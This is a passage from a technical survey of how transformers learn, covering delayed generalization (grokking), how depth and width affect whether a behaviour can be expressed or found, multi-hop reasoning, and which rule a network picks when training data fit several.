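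Other tests were less favourable to the formula than Truong and colleagues suggest. The formula predicts that cutting the learning rate to a tenth will make the delay about ten times as long, but the time to generalize grew 57-fold. The delay was about 3.5 times as long for multiplication modulo 97 as for addition, although the logarithm in the formula was only about a fifth larger. When they varied the modulus, the delay changed in the direction the formula predicts, and predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) is more empirical and fits a power law to the time of generalization across 384 combinations of settings.

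Truong and colleagues also used their formula to forecast the delay before generalization. The developer tracks V for about 100 steps after the network has fitted its examples, estimates how fast and how far V will fall, and calculates the remaining delay. Over 60 runs, the forecast was off by 34.6% on average and was usually too long. Always guessing the average delay would have been more accurate, since the delays varied by only about 19%. All 60 runs used one task and one setting at which networks reliably generalized, so they test how well the method predicts when a network will generalize, but not whether it will generalize at all.

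The formula also assumes that shrinking weights end the delay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) cautions that although weight size and grokking are clearly correlated, the causal relationship is unclear.

### Model size and the time needed to memorise

Whether generalization is delayed depends partly on the size of the network. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers of many widths on division modulo various primes, using half of each division table. They ran each combination of width and prime with ten random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices.

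They measured two times, both in epochs (passes through the training examples). Generalization time is how long the network takes to reach 99% accuracy on held-out entries. Memorization time is how long a network of the same size takes to fit 99% of an equally large set of examples with random labels, which have no rule to learn. They counted a network size as grokking consistently only if all ten seeds fitted the training examples before generalizing.

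As the networks grew, Song and Ye found three regimes:

- The smallest networks learned neither the training entries nor the held-out ones within the training budget.
- Somewhat larger networks generalized with no delay. For them, the generalization time was shorter than the memorisation time.
- Larger networks memorised first and generalized later.

The second regime includes networks that had room to memorise all the training labels. Song and Ye estimated that their transformers could store about 0.785 bits per weight. For the prime 113, the training labels total about 43,000 bits, so roughly 55,000 weights could store them. Networks somewhat larger than this still generalized immediately, because they learned the rule faster than they could store the answers.

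Larger networks memorise much faster. According to a fitted curve, a network needs about 3,100 epochs to memorise labels that fill half its capacity, but only 21 if they fill a twentieth. Generalization time also falls with size, but less steeply at first, so the two times eventually cross. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the network size at which they crossed put the primes in nearly the same order as the size at which consistent grokking began (rank correlation 0.988), although grokking began at about 32% fewer weights than the crossing.

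Song and Ye then extrapolated to larger primes. As the prime grows, the table takes longer to memorise, while the fitted generalization time falls slightly. The range of network sizes at which memorising is faster than generalizing therefore narrows, and in the fitted curves it vanishes at 167.89 (95% interval 148.84 to 193.38). Above that value, no network of any size should grok consistently. When they trained networks on larger primes, they found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199, which supports the predicted trend but not the exact boundary.

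Models in these experiments can generalize without grokking. A delay of zero means that accuracy on held-out entries rose at least as early as accuracy on the training entries. A size is also not counted as "consistent" if just one of its ten seeds has no delay, even if the other nine grok.

The results cover small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, and the gap between the crossing and the onset changes with the training settings. Too few runs with other depths and starting weights gave usable comparisons to show whether the pattern holds for them.

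### Comparison generalizes off-distribution but composition does not

All these arithmetic experiments test the network on random entries from the same table as its training examples. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) also tests off-distribution cases, on two tasks.

The first task was composition, which here meant combining two facts stored in the network's weights. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The network had to answer without writing out the intermediate step. The training data included all 40,000 single facts about an artificial world of 2,000 entities, but the two-step training questions used only 95% of those facts. Off-distribution questions combined facts from the remaining 5%, which the network had seen only one at a time.

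An eight-layer transformer fitted its training data in about 14,000 steps. It then answered at most 9.2% of the held-out questions about the ordinary 95% of facts. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them. On off-distribution questions, it showed no sign of generalizing even after two million steps. Larger networks learned in fewer steps but also failed to generalize to off-distribution questions.

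Shortening the delay did not help either. When the training data contained 18 two-step questions for each fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on held-out questions before it had finished fitting the training data, but its off-distribution accuracy was still zero.

In the second task, comparison, the network learned attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to say which of two entities was younger. Again, some facts appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a comparison. The network grokked this task too, and this time it also learned to answer the off-distribution questions.

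To find out why, Wang and colleagues traced how information moves through the network by replacing one internal state with the corresponding state from a slightly different question and checking whether the answer changed. For composition, the lower layers look up the intermediate entity (Michelle) and the upper layers look up the second fact (her year of birth). Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers need their own copies of the facts. Training encourages storing a copy there only if the fact appears as the second step of some training question, and the facts in the 5% never do. In the off-distribution questions, the middle of the network contained the right intermediate entity, but the upper layers had no fact about it to retrieve.

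In the comparison task, the network retrieves both facts in parallel in the lower layers, which store all the individual facts. The upper layers only compare the two values. A fact that never appeared in a training comparison is therefore as accessible as any other.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) supports this account with questions in which only one of the two facts is off-distribution. Accuracy noticeably improved late in training when the first fact was off-distribution, but stayed near chance when the second was. Other models may not do the lookups in as clear an order, though. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) cites work in which researchers could read the answer from an earlier layer than the intermediate entity.

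Wang and colleagues also tried a transformer whose last four layers reuse the weights of the first four, so a fact stored once is available for both lookups. It did learn to answer off-distribution questions, though much later than it learned to answer held-out ones.

The success of this change does not show that the ordinary transformer cannot express the behaviour. Its upper layers already held copies of tens of thousands of facts, and the missing 5% is only 2,000 more. The better explanation is that the training data underdetermined the behaviour. A network without the extra copies fits the data just as well, and weight decay favours it because it stores less. In line with this, *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) keeps the ordinary architecture, changes only the training distribution, and examines which parts of that change are associated with off-distribution success.

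### What grokked circuits do with new facts

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (January 2026), He, Zhang and colleagues studied transformers with shared weights on the same composition task. Their network fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to find the right intermediate entity for off-distribution questions, but it reliably answered them correctly only after a million steps.

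Better training data eliminated most of this wait. The researchers added two-step questions that paired each held-out fact with an ordinary one, using the held-out fact as the first step in some questions and the second in others. Within 300,000 training steps, the network could answer questions that combined two held-out facts, and it found the intermediate entity on the way, as the grokked network did.

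When He and colleagues added only the questions that used held-out facts as the second step, accuracy on unseen questions again rose late, but the network no longer found the right intermediate entity in its middle layers. They call this "fake" grokking. The accuracy curve alone could not distinguish it from real grokking, but further training on 2,000 new facts did. The fake-grokked network memorised these facts but could not combine them with old ones, while the network with the real circuit could immediately use a new fact as the first step.

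Even that network failed when it needed a new fact for the second step, although it identified the right intermediate entity. To succeed, it needed either another long period of training or many more examples involving the new facts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the failure comes only from where facts are stored, since the shared layers should make one copy of a fact available to both steps. The network seems to have learned to combine only the facts it had trained on for long enough, rather than learning a general rule for combining facts. He and colleagues studied only transformers with shared weights and did not search widely for other conditions that produce fake grokking.

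### What a longer wait can repair

Grokking shows that a network can generalize late to held-out examples of the task it trained on, but not that longer training will fix a failure on off-distribution inputs. Longer training can fix such a failure only if the circuit that forms also works on those inputs. This happened in the comparison task, but in the composition task two million training steps made no difference.

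In the approval example, suppose the assistant has memorised the routine requests in its training data but makes mistakes on new ones. This resembles Power and colleagues' experiment, and longer training could well help. If the assistant handles all routine requests correctly but makes mistakes on unusual ones, the situation is closer to composition. The simpler, one-condition rule already fits the training data, and if weight decay favours circuits that need smaller weights, more training is likely to strengthen that rule.

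If the training data included unusual requests, the assistant would have to memorise them as exceptions or learn the approval rule. With enough exceptions, learning the rule takes less capacity than memorising them, and training for longer might lead the assistant to generalise.

### Measurements to take during the wait

Before training for longer in the hope of delayed generalization, a developer can check whether the training data use each piece of information in the way the failing inputs require. In the composition task, this check would have shown that 5% of the facts never appeared as a second step. Finding such a gap takes very little work, and it is strong evidence that longer training won't help an ordinary transformer generalize to those inputs.

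During training, the developer should measure accuracy on off-distribution inputs separately from accuracy on held-out ones, because a rise in held-out accuracy alone is no reason to expect off-distribution accuracy to rise later. The off-distribution inputs should also be grouped by what is new about them, since training longer may help with one group and not another, as it did for questions with an unfamiliar first fact. An early rise in a group's accuracy is evidence for training longer. Accuracy that stays at zero is harder to interpret, since the shared-weight transformer also failed for a long time before it succeeded, and a curve fitted to that period would not have predicted the later rise.

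The size of the weights is easy to track. If it is still falling after the network has fitted its examples, the network is still moving from one solution to another, which is a weak reason to keep training. Once it has levelled off, there is less reason to expect a change. In either case, the size of the weights does not show whether a new solution will work on off-distribution inputs.

In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) offer a way to detect rule learning without knowing what mechanism the network ends up using. They trained transformers to compute tables that score how well two short sequences match, and added four random bits to the end of each target. No rule predicts these bits, so the network can only memorise them. If it gets the tables right before the random bits, it is probably learning something that the examples share. Early in learning, training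 accuracy on the tables minus training accuracy on the random bits roughly matched accuracy on held-out examples. If both training accuracies rise together while held-out accuracy stays low, the network is probably memorising.

They also used the probe to study a case in which more data slowed learning. Generalization took the fewest steps at an intermediate number of examples, so slow generalization on a large dataset does not necessarily mean that the network needs more data of the same kind.

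Measurements inside the network are the most informative, but only if they target the missing step in the computation. He and colleagues' network found the right intermediate entity for off-distribution questions hundreds of thousands of training steps before it could answer them, so the early sign justified waiting in that case. Wang and colleagues' ordinary transformer also found the right entity but never answered the questions. Its developer would have needed to test whether the upper layers could retrieve the second fact, and whether they were getting better at it.

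## Experiments that vary depth and width

A developer can train many networks that differ only in depth or width and see which ones learn the behaviour. Researchers call this a sweep. It is a cruder test than measuring inside a network, but it doesn't require any idea of what to look for there.

If only networks with at least four layers can express a behaviour, three-layer networks should fail however long they train and whatever their random starting weights, while some four-layer networks should succeed. A harder version of the behaviour should require more layers. If a network can express the behaviour but training hasn't found it, networks of the same depth should succeed more often when they are wider, train for longer or get more random starts, since each of these gives training more chances to find the right weights.

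Real sweeps are harder to interpret, because depth affects both what a network can express and how well it trains. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) lists the losses of 30 transformers of different shapes. At a width of 512, going from 16 layers to 24 raised the loss slightly, from 3.435 to 3.468. Among models with about 1.1 billion weights, the loss was 2.821 with 24 layers and 2.978 with 80 narrower ones. At a fixed width, a deeper network can express everything a shallower one can, because an added layer with all its weights at zero passes its input on unchanged, so if the deeper network does worse, the cause is training.

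A depth sweep can also miss a real limit. Malach and Yehudai (2021) prove in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* that gradient descent on a deep network can learn a function only if shallow networks can approximate it at least weakly. If they cannot, training fails at every depth, even where the right weights exist. A depth threshold therefore appears only for behaviours that shallow networks can get partly right.

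### One more layer for each block

The clearest depth threshold comes from Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025). In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, they proved where the threshold should be, then trained transformers to check. Their task uses strings of alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a. For example, aabbba has three blocks. The transformer reads a string with a known number of blocks and must decide at each position whether the last block has begun.

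For three blocks, the last one has begun if the current symbol is an a and a b has already appeared. One layer can check this, because attention can count the b's so far. For four blocks, the last one has begun if the current symbol is a b and some earlier a came after a b. The network has to mark such a's before it can count them, which takes a second layer. In general, a transformer with k layers can solve the task for k + 2 blocks but not for k + 3.

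To prove the second half, Yang and colleagues draw each string as a path on a grid, with a step to the right for every a and a step up for every b. Each test in the first layer compares counts, so it divides the grid along a straight line. There are finitely many tests, so a large enough grid contains a large rectangle that none of the lines cross. They fix the beginning and end of the string so that the path through the middle stays inside this rectangle, while the symbols there can still vary. Each first-layer test then gives the same result throughout the middle, so the network can do no more there than a network with one fewer layer. Repeating this step leaves a single layer, whose output depends on the number of a's and b's in the middle but not on their order. Since the order changes the number of blocks, the network must get some string wrong.

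The theorem covers transformers with a causal mask, no position codes, and fixed precision everywhere except in the sums inside attention. The weights must also stay the same at every input length. (Another version covers several common position codes, using different languages.)

For each number of blocks, Yang and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 10 layers on 800 strings of 201 to 250 symbols. They tried two widths and two learning rates, trained for at most 25 passes through the data, and tested on strings of up to 400 symbols. A string counted as correct only if the transformer was right at every position. The table gives the accuracy in percent. Bold marks the smallest depth at which the theorem allows a perfect solution.

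| Blocks | 1 layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **100** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 22 | **100** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 11 | 51 | **100** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 37 | **100** | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 49 | **100** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
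| 8 | 5 | 6 | 19 | 52 | 75 | **95** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 24 | 29 | 66 | **95** | 99 | 98 | 93 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 49 | 77 | **96** | 96 | 98 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 46 | 31 | **96** | 89 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 21 | 30 | 27 | **62** |

For every number of blocks from 3 to 11, the smallest depth that reached 95% was exactly what the theorem predicts. This is good evidence that depth was the limit. Training might also have more trouble finding a solution as the number of blocks grows, but there is no obvious reason why that would match the theorem's predictions so closely.

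### Partial success below the threshold and failure above it

A five-layer network got 75% of the eight-block strings right, and a seven-layer network got 77% of the ten-block strings right. These scores are consistent with the theorem, which shows only that neither network can be right on every string at every length. A shallow network could get most random strings of a few hundred symbols right by using counts as a rough guide to order, since a position with many a's and b's before it is usually in a late block. If so, it should fail on strings with very uneven blocks.

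More training might well raise the 75% score, but it could not produce a network that is right at every length. A developer who knew only the score would probably guess that the network was learning slowly.

The transformer with ten layers scored 62% on twelve blocks even though suitable weights exist, so the failure must come from training or the data. Yang and colleagues mention width, data diversity and the training dynamics of deeper networks as possible factors. Other cells also suggest that depth made training harder, since accuracy on eleven blocks fell from 96% with nine layers to 89% with ten. But the sweep did not vary the number of training steps or strings, so it does not show whether the twelve-block task is slow to learn or search-hard. For the same reason, it shows that the threshold moves with depth, but not that the threshold would stay the same if training continued.

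Perfect accuracy on 400 symbols is good evidence that a network has learned the rule, but it isn't proof. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that for transformers with two or more layers, no algorithm can compute a training length that would guarantee correct answers at all greater lengths. There is no general formula for how long a test must be to make certain.

### A depth threshold that appears only off-distribution

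In the block experiments, shallow networks failed on strings that differed from their training strings only in length. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a threshold that would not have shown up in training accuracy. They trained transformers to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, using 250 random seeds for each network size, and tested them on sequences of 60.

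One-layer networks were almost perfect at length 30, but they all failed at length 60, whatever their width or random seed. With two layers and eight attention heads per layer, about three quarters of the runs succeeded. This is the pattern to expect if one-layer networks cannot express the behaviour.

A single layer may still be able to count to 60. Perhaps training on short sequences leads to a different solution that only works up to length 30. Training one-layer networks directly on sequences of 60 numbers would test this. If they learned those sequences, that would show that one layer is enough for that length.

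### Multi-step lookup needs both depth and data

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues studied a task that a model can fail for two reasons at once. They invented a world of 500 people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training data contained every fact and some questions that combine facts, for example "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The model had to answer without first writing down the intermediate person. The test used combinations that were not in the training data.

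A 12-layer transformer trained from scratch on 20,000 two-step questions answered 99.9% of new two-step questions correctly. Training on 20,000 three-step questions gave 2.5% accuracy, and training on 20,000 four-step questions gave 2.0%. With 10 times as much data, accuracy on three-step questions rose to 94.6%. Accuracy on four-step questions was 6.3% with one million training questions and 100% with two million, which is 100 times the original number.

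A developer who stopped at a million questions could easily have concluded that the architecture could not take four steps, and larger models would have seemed to confirm it. Yao and colleagues also trained networks with up to 770 million weights on a smaller world with 250 people and 10 relations. These networks needed about as much data as the 12-layer network, 5 times the base amount for three steps and 20 times for four.

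The network needs more data for longer tasks because they allow more combinations of relations. There are 20 × 20, or 400, ways to choose two relations but 20<sup>4</sup>, or 160,000, ways to choose four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, the network learned the four-step task from the base amount of data, though it still had to combine four facts.

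Depth also affected accuracy. One experiment used the smaller world to test networks of 2 to 5 layers, with enough training data for a 12-layer network to succeed. The table shows the accuracy in percent.

| Steps | Data multiplier | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 20 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

With a success threshold of 90%, each extra step takes one extra layer. With the 80% threshold that Yao and colleagues use elsewhere, three and four steps both take four layers. They call these experiments preliminary, and there are only three data points.

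Measurements inside the 12-layer network make linear growth more plausible. Swapping internal states between questions showed that the first intermediate person mattered most in the first layer, the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later people in later layers. The network was looking up one person after another across its layers.

They also prove that depth must grow in proportion to the number of steps, but the bound is very weak for networks of this size. For k steps, it requires at least k/(8pdH) layers, where p is the number of bits of precision, d the width and H the number of heads. With 16 bits, a width of 768 and 12 heads, it requires a second layer only after more than a million steps. The proof also assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the person in the question. In a different lookup task, without a causal mask, Wang and colleagues needed a number of layers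 that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. So although training led these networks to do one lookup per layer, they may be able to express other methods.

The two limits have different remedies. With ample data, a three-layer network scored 55% on three-step questions and a four-layer network scored 100%. A 12-layer network scored 12.6% on the same kind of question when trained on twice the base amount of data, and 99.9% when trained on more. Varying depth with too little data would produce failures at every depth, which might suggest that transformers cannot do the task. Varying the amount of data in a two-layer network might suggest the same.

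A curriculum greatly reduced the amount of training data needed, without adding any layers. In the larger world, the network trained first on two-step questions, then on two- and three-step questions together, and finally on all three kinds. It reached perfect accuracy on four-step questions with 5 times the base amount of them instead of 100 times. Including the easier questions, the total was about 232,000 questions instead of two million. The architecture and the total number of training steps were unchanged, so this success shows that the network could already express the solution, and that training on so few four-step questions without a curriculum had failed to find it.

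Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped much less, and the four-step task still needed 100 times the base amount of data. Wang and colleagues proved that a mixture is enough in their simplified setting, so the order of the examples seems to matter more in ordinary training than their proof suggests. All these runs lasted 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Generalization can arrive late in training, so longer runs might have needed less data.

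### One run per size can mislead

Most sweeps train one network of each size, which is risky when runs that differ only in their random seed have very different results. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

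Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers in one sweep and at two heads per layer in another. Networks had to be larger before most runs succeeded. Someone who trained one network per size would probably see accuracy jump at a size where success was already common, and would mistake that size for the minimum the task requires. The real minimum is no larger than the smallest network that succeeded in any run.

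Widening a network can at first make training less likely to succeed. On the counting task with four layers, the share of successful runs fell and then rose as the networks got wider. The successful runs kept getting better as width increased.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation in Pythia, a family of small language models with copies saved throughout training. They examined ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of digits. Only some seeds of the smaller models learned to do this, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

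The skill appeared when several attention heads began to attend to the right positions. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first saved copy of the model that had the skill and inserted them into the previous copy. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy could already do the rest of the computation.

Baherwani and colleagues then trained small transformers on an artificial task in which each output bit is the parity of 3 of 16 input bits. More heads consistently lowered the loss. With the total width fixed at 128, even a model with 128 heads of dimension 1 learned the task quickly. They suggest that each head gives training a separate chance to find a useful pattern, so with more heads, at least one is more likely to succeed. Adding layers, however, made the results worse.

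When training fails to find a solution, the result can also look like a hard threshold. In another of their tasks, each cell in a row changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Four-layer transformers learned this with 256 cells but made no progress in 10,000 steps with 512. After the researchers biased attention towards the right cells, the models began to learn within about 100 steps, regardless of the number of cells. This shows that the difficulty lay in the attention pattern. It does not quite prove that the network could express the pattern at 512 cells without help, because the bias supplied part of it.

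### Trading width for data, time and luck

Hidden parities make it possible to study the effect of width on search alone, because a handful of units can already express them. Edelman and colleagues turned the SQ bound for these parities into a trade between four resources: the number of weights r, the number of steps T, the error τ in each slope, and the chance of success δ. An error of τ takes about 1/τ² examples. If

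r × T / τ² ≤ (δ/2) × (number of candidate sets),

then for some parity, the first T steps will, with probability at least 1 − δ, not depend on the target at all.

If 10 of 100 bits are relevant, the model has one million weights, and slopes are accurate to 0.01, training needs at least about 870 steps to be nearly certain of success. Using ten times as many weights would lower this minimum to about 87 steps, as would accepting a one-in-ten chance of success per run and restarting whenever a run fails.

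Their theory also explains how width can replace data. Suppose each unit starts with connections to s randomly chosen bits, and 4 of 100 bits matter. If s is 20, about one unit in 800 starts connected to all four relevant bits. If s is 10, only about one in 19,000 does, but that unit has 6 irrelevant bits to rule out instead of 16. With four relevant bits, halving s multiplies the necessary width by roughly 16 and divides the number of examples by roughly 8, within the range of s that their theorem covers.

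In about 200,000 training runs, Edelman and colleagues varied network width from 10 to 100,000 units and dataset size from 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often and in fewer steps. Narrower networks sometimes did worse with more data. Greater width also tended to improve accuracy on new examples in 16 classification tasks with real tabular data, although nobody knows how wide a network those tasks require.

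### The width to represent a parity and the width to discover it

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, compare the width a two-layer network needs to represent a parity with the width it needs to discover one. Once the k relevant bits are known, a width of order k is enough to represent the parity, however many other bits the input has. Discovering those bits from noisy gradients can require a much larger width.

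The slope for one relevant bit at one unit carries a useful signal only if the unit also responds to the other k − 1 relevant bits. A unit connected to all D input bits always does, but its signal is only about 1/D<sup>(k−1)/2</sup>. A unit connected to a pool of s bits has a stronger signal, about 1/s<sup>(k−1)/2</sup>, if its pool contains those relevant bits. To make sure that some pool does, the network needs about (D/s)<sup>k−1</sup> units, multiplied by a factor that grows like log D.

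With 100 bits, 4 of them relevant, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the choices look like this:

| Bits in each pool | Units needed | Size of the signal | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 4 | 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 25 | 64 | 1/125 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1/32 | 1,000 |

The first row needs about four units because the network must be able to represent the answer. Apart from that minimum, width multiplied by the number of examples stays near D<sup>k−1</sup>, here one million. Singh and colleagues prove an almost matching lower bound, so no choice of starting weights gets the product far below this value in their model. If every training step uses fresh examples, the number of examples also measures training time, so a narrow network can still discover the parity but has to train for longer.

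The width in the lower bound is effective width, the number of independent functions needed to approximate what all the units compute. A thousand units with identical weights have an effective width of 1. Adding units therefore speeds up discovery only if they respond to the input in different ways. That may be why training times levelled off as width increased in Barak and colleagues' parity experiments.

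This frontier depends on several assumptions that ordinary training may not satisfy. The proof allows the worst-case error within the tolerance and treats opposite signs of a weight as equivalent. Without this equivalence, the proven lower bound is weaker by a factor of D. Trading width for time also assumes that the network barely changes while evidence about the relevant bits accumulates, which is most plausible on the long initial plateau.

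Singh and colleagues trained networks to compute the parity of 3 bits among D input bits, where D was 5, 7, 9 or 11. They added up the estimated effective width over all steps until the network succeeded, and this total grew roughly as D², as predicted. But D² varies less than fivefold over this range, and the largest problem has only 165 candidate sets of 3 bits, so the experiments are a weak test of the exponent.

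On 10 bits, greater effective width kept reducing the time needed to fit the training examples. The time needed to get new examples right also fell at first, but rose beyond a certain width. The researchers suggest that the output layer of a very wide network fits the examples so quickly that little error remains to train the first layer. Song and Ye's larger networks, which memorised before they generalised, may have had the same problem.

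### When a wider model succeeds and a narrow one fails

A network can be too narrow to express a function, as the proofs about composing functions and about smooth fits show. But a wider network can also succeed because training finds a solution more easily, and a plot of accuracy against width looks much the same in both cases.

Zhao and colleagues found this ambiguity in pretrained language models. They took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, replaced part of the final layers with random weights, and trained them further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, the larger model consistently relearned the answer format. Some of the smaller model's 80 runs did too, but others scored close to zero. When questions made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 of the smaller model's runs scored around or above the 25% expected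 from guessing among valid answers, so it was able to express the format. The average score at 10% alone could have led a reader to conclude that it lacked the capacity.

The same caution applies to the approval rule, which six threshold units can express when 5 of 40 conditions matter. If a network with 10 such units failed to learn the rule from data that included unusual requests, and one with 1,000 succeeded, the extra 990 units would have helped training find the rule. The developer could keep the narrow network and try more seeds, more steps or easier examples first. If no construction is known for a behaviour, one successful run of the narrow network would prove that it can express the behaviour on the inputs tested, however many other runs had failed.

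## Experiments where the training data fit more than one behaviour

Even a small network can express the approval rule, and a single training step uses more queries than the lower bound requires. The network can still reach zero training loss and learn the wrong rule, because another rule may fit the training requests equally well.

### A condition that never holds in training

Suppose that 5 of the 40 conditions matter and that the training requests include every combination of four of them. The fifth condition, that the request comes from a contractor, never holds in training. The rule "ask when an odd number of the other four hold" then gives the right answer to every training request. When a contractor makes a request, the fifth condition adds one to the count, which changes odd to even or even to odd, so the four-condition rule gives the wrong answer.

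Further training on the same data never penalises this rule. If the network codes the conditions as 0 and 1, the weights on the contractor condition receive no gradient, because that input is 0 in every training example. They keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them.

The error rate on contractor requests helps show why a network failed. A network that has failed to find a hidden parity performs at chance, so it is right about half the time, while one that has learned the four-condition rule is wrong every time. This second failure is easy to miss in overall accuracy, which is still 99% if contractors send only 1% of requests after deployment.

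### A preference for functions of low degree

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied which function a network learns when several fit the training data. They write each input as +1 or −1, and here −1 means that a condition holds. Any function of such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of them, and its degree is the number of inputs in the longest product. The five-condition rule is a product of five inputs, so it has degree 5. When the fifth input is always +1 in training, the product of the other four fits equally well and has degree 4.

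Even two conditions are enough to show the effect, if they never both hold in training:

| First condition | Second condition | In training? | Parity, x₁x₂ (degree 2) | Alternative, x₁ + x₂ − 1 (degree 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | No | +1 | −3 |

If a negative output means "ask", the alternative amounts to asking whenever either condition holds. It is wrong only in the last row, which never appears in training.

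Abbe and colleagues proved that, in three simplified models, training ends close to the lowest-degree function that fits the training data. In one of these, the random features model, the first layer has fixed random weights and training adjusts only the output weights. A random unit responds weakly to a product of k inputs, so reproducing that product takes output weights whose squares sum to order d<sup>k</sup>, where d is the total number of inputs. With 40 inputs, this sum is roughly 40 times larger for a product of five than for a product of four. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the fitting function with the smallest output weights, which is the one of lowest degree. The proof applies as d and the network grow, for certain activation functions (the response curves of the units) and for targets that depend on a fixed number of inputs.

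The other two models are linear networks, one with a separate chain of weights for each input and one with two fully connected layers. The target is a weighted sum of the inputs, one input never changes during training, and the starting weights are small. The network learns a constant in place of that input's effect, so its output doesn't respond when the input later changes.

The preference for low-degree functions has been observed in transformers but not proved. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers without a causal mask on three functions of 15 inputs, with ten runs each, and the transformers learned functions very close to the lowest-degree ones that fit the training data. MLPs with four hidden layers learned a mixture of the low-degree and high-degree functions, and large learning rates could increase the high-degree share.

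The preference can also disappear. With a causal mask and no position codes, transformers learned a roughly equal mixture in two of eight arrangements of a two-bit parity. When the input contained only the four bits of a parity, a transformer almost recovered the full rule, although one bit had never changed in training. Adding a few irrelevant bits brought the preference back. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) reports that when the inputs were not simple yes/no values, a transformer consistently learned a function of degree 4, although a linear one would have fitted.

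*Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-condition case. An ordinary transformer scored 100% on the combinations in training and 0% on the missing one in all five runs. The researchers then added adjustable numbers to the attention scores, initially set to favour attention between the two relevant inputs. With this change, all five runs scored 100% on both the training combinations and the missing one. This shows that a very small change to the design is enough for training to find the right rule on the same data, but the method doesn't help a developer who doesn't know which inputs matter. Building the same attention pattern into the ordinary starting weights did not help, because training removed it.

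The approval rule has 35 irrelevant conditions, which is well inside the range where the preference is strong. A transformer without a causal mask would probably learn the four-condition rule, and the developer could predict its mistakes before testing it.

### Identical transformers that learn different rules

In other tasks, the random start determines which rule a network learns. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Each training string either had properly nested brackets or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify the training strings correctly by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts. The two rules give different answers on strings such as "))((", which have equal counts but incorrect nesting.

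All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the training kind. On the separating strings, most followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule, and a small group went by the first symbol alone. Networks with two or three layers could learn either main rule, depending on the seed and settings. Weight decay favoured nesting in two-layer networks but counting in three-layer ones, so developers cannot rely on it to favour the rule they want. Li and colleagues could usually tell which rule a network would follow from its attention patterns on ordinary strings. This may help a developer who has no off-distribution examples.

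*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in a task with one correct answer for every input. Two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer and no position codes read 16 different whole numbers and wrote them out in order. The networks saw the same training data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All the networks in the comparison sorted lists of 16 perfectly.

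The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each trained network. Some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to almost zero. The networks that still sorted had learned a single-stage algorithm, in which the first attention layer seems to collect several candidates for the next number and later parts of the network choose among them. The others had learned a two-stage algorithm that needs both attention layers. Only the two-stage networks could sort much longer lists.

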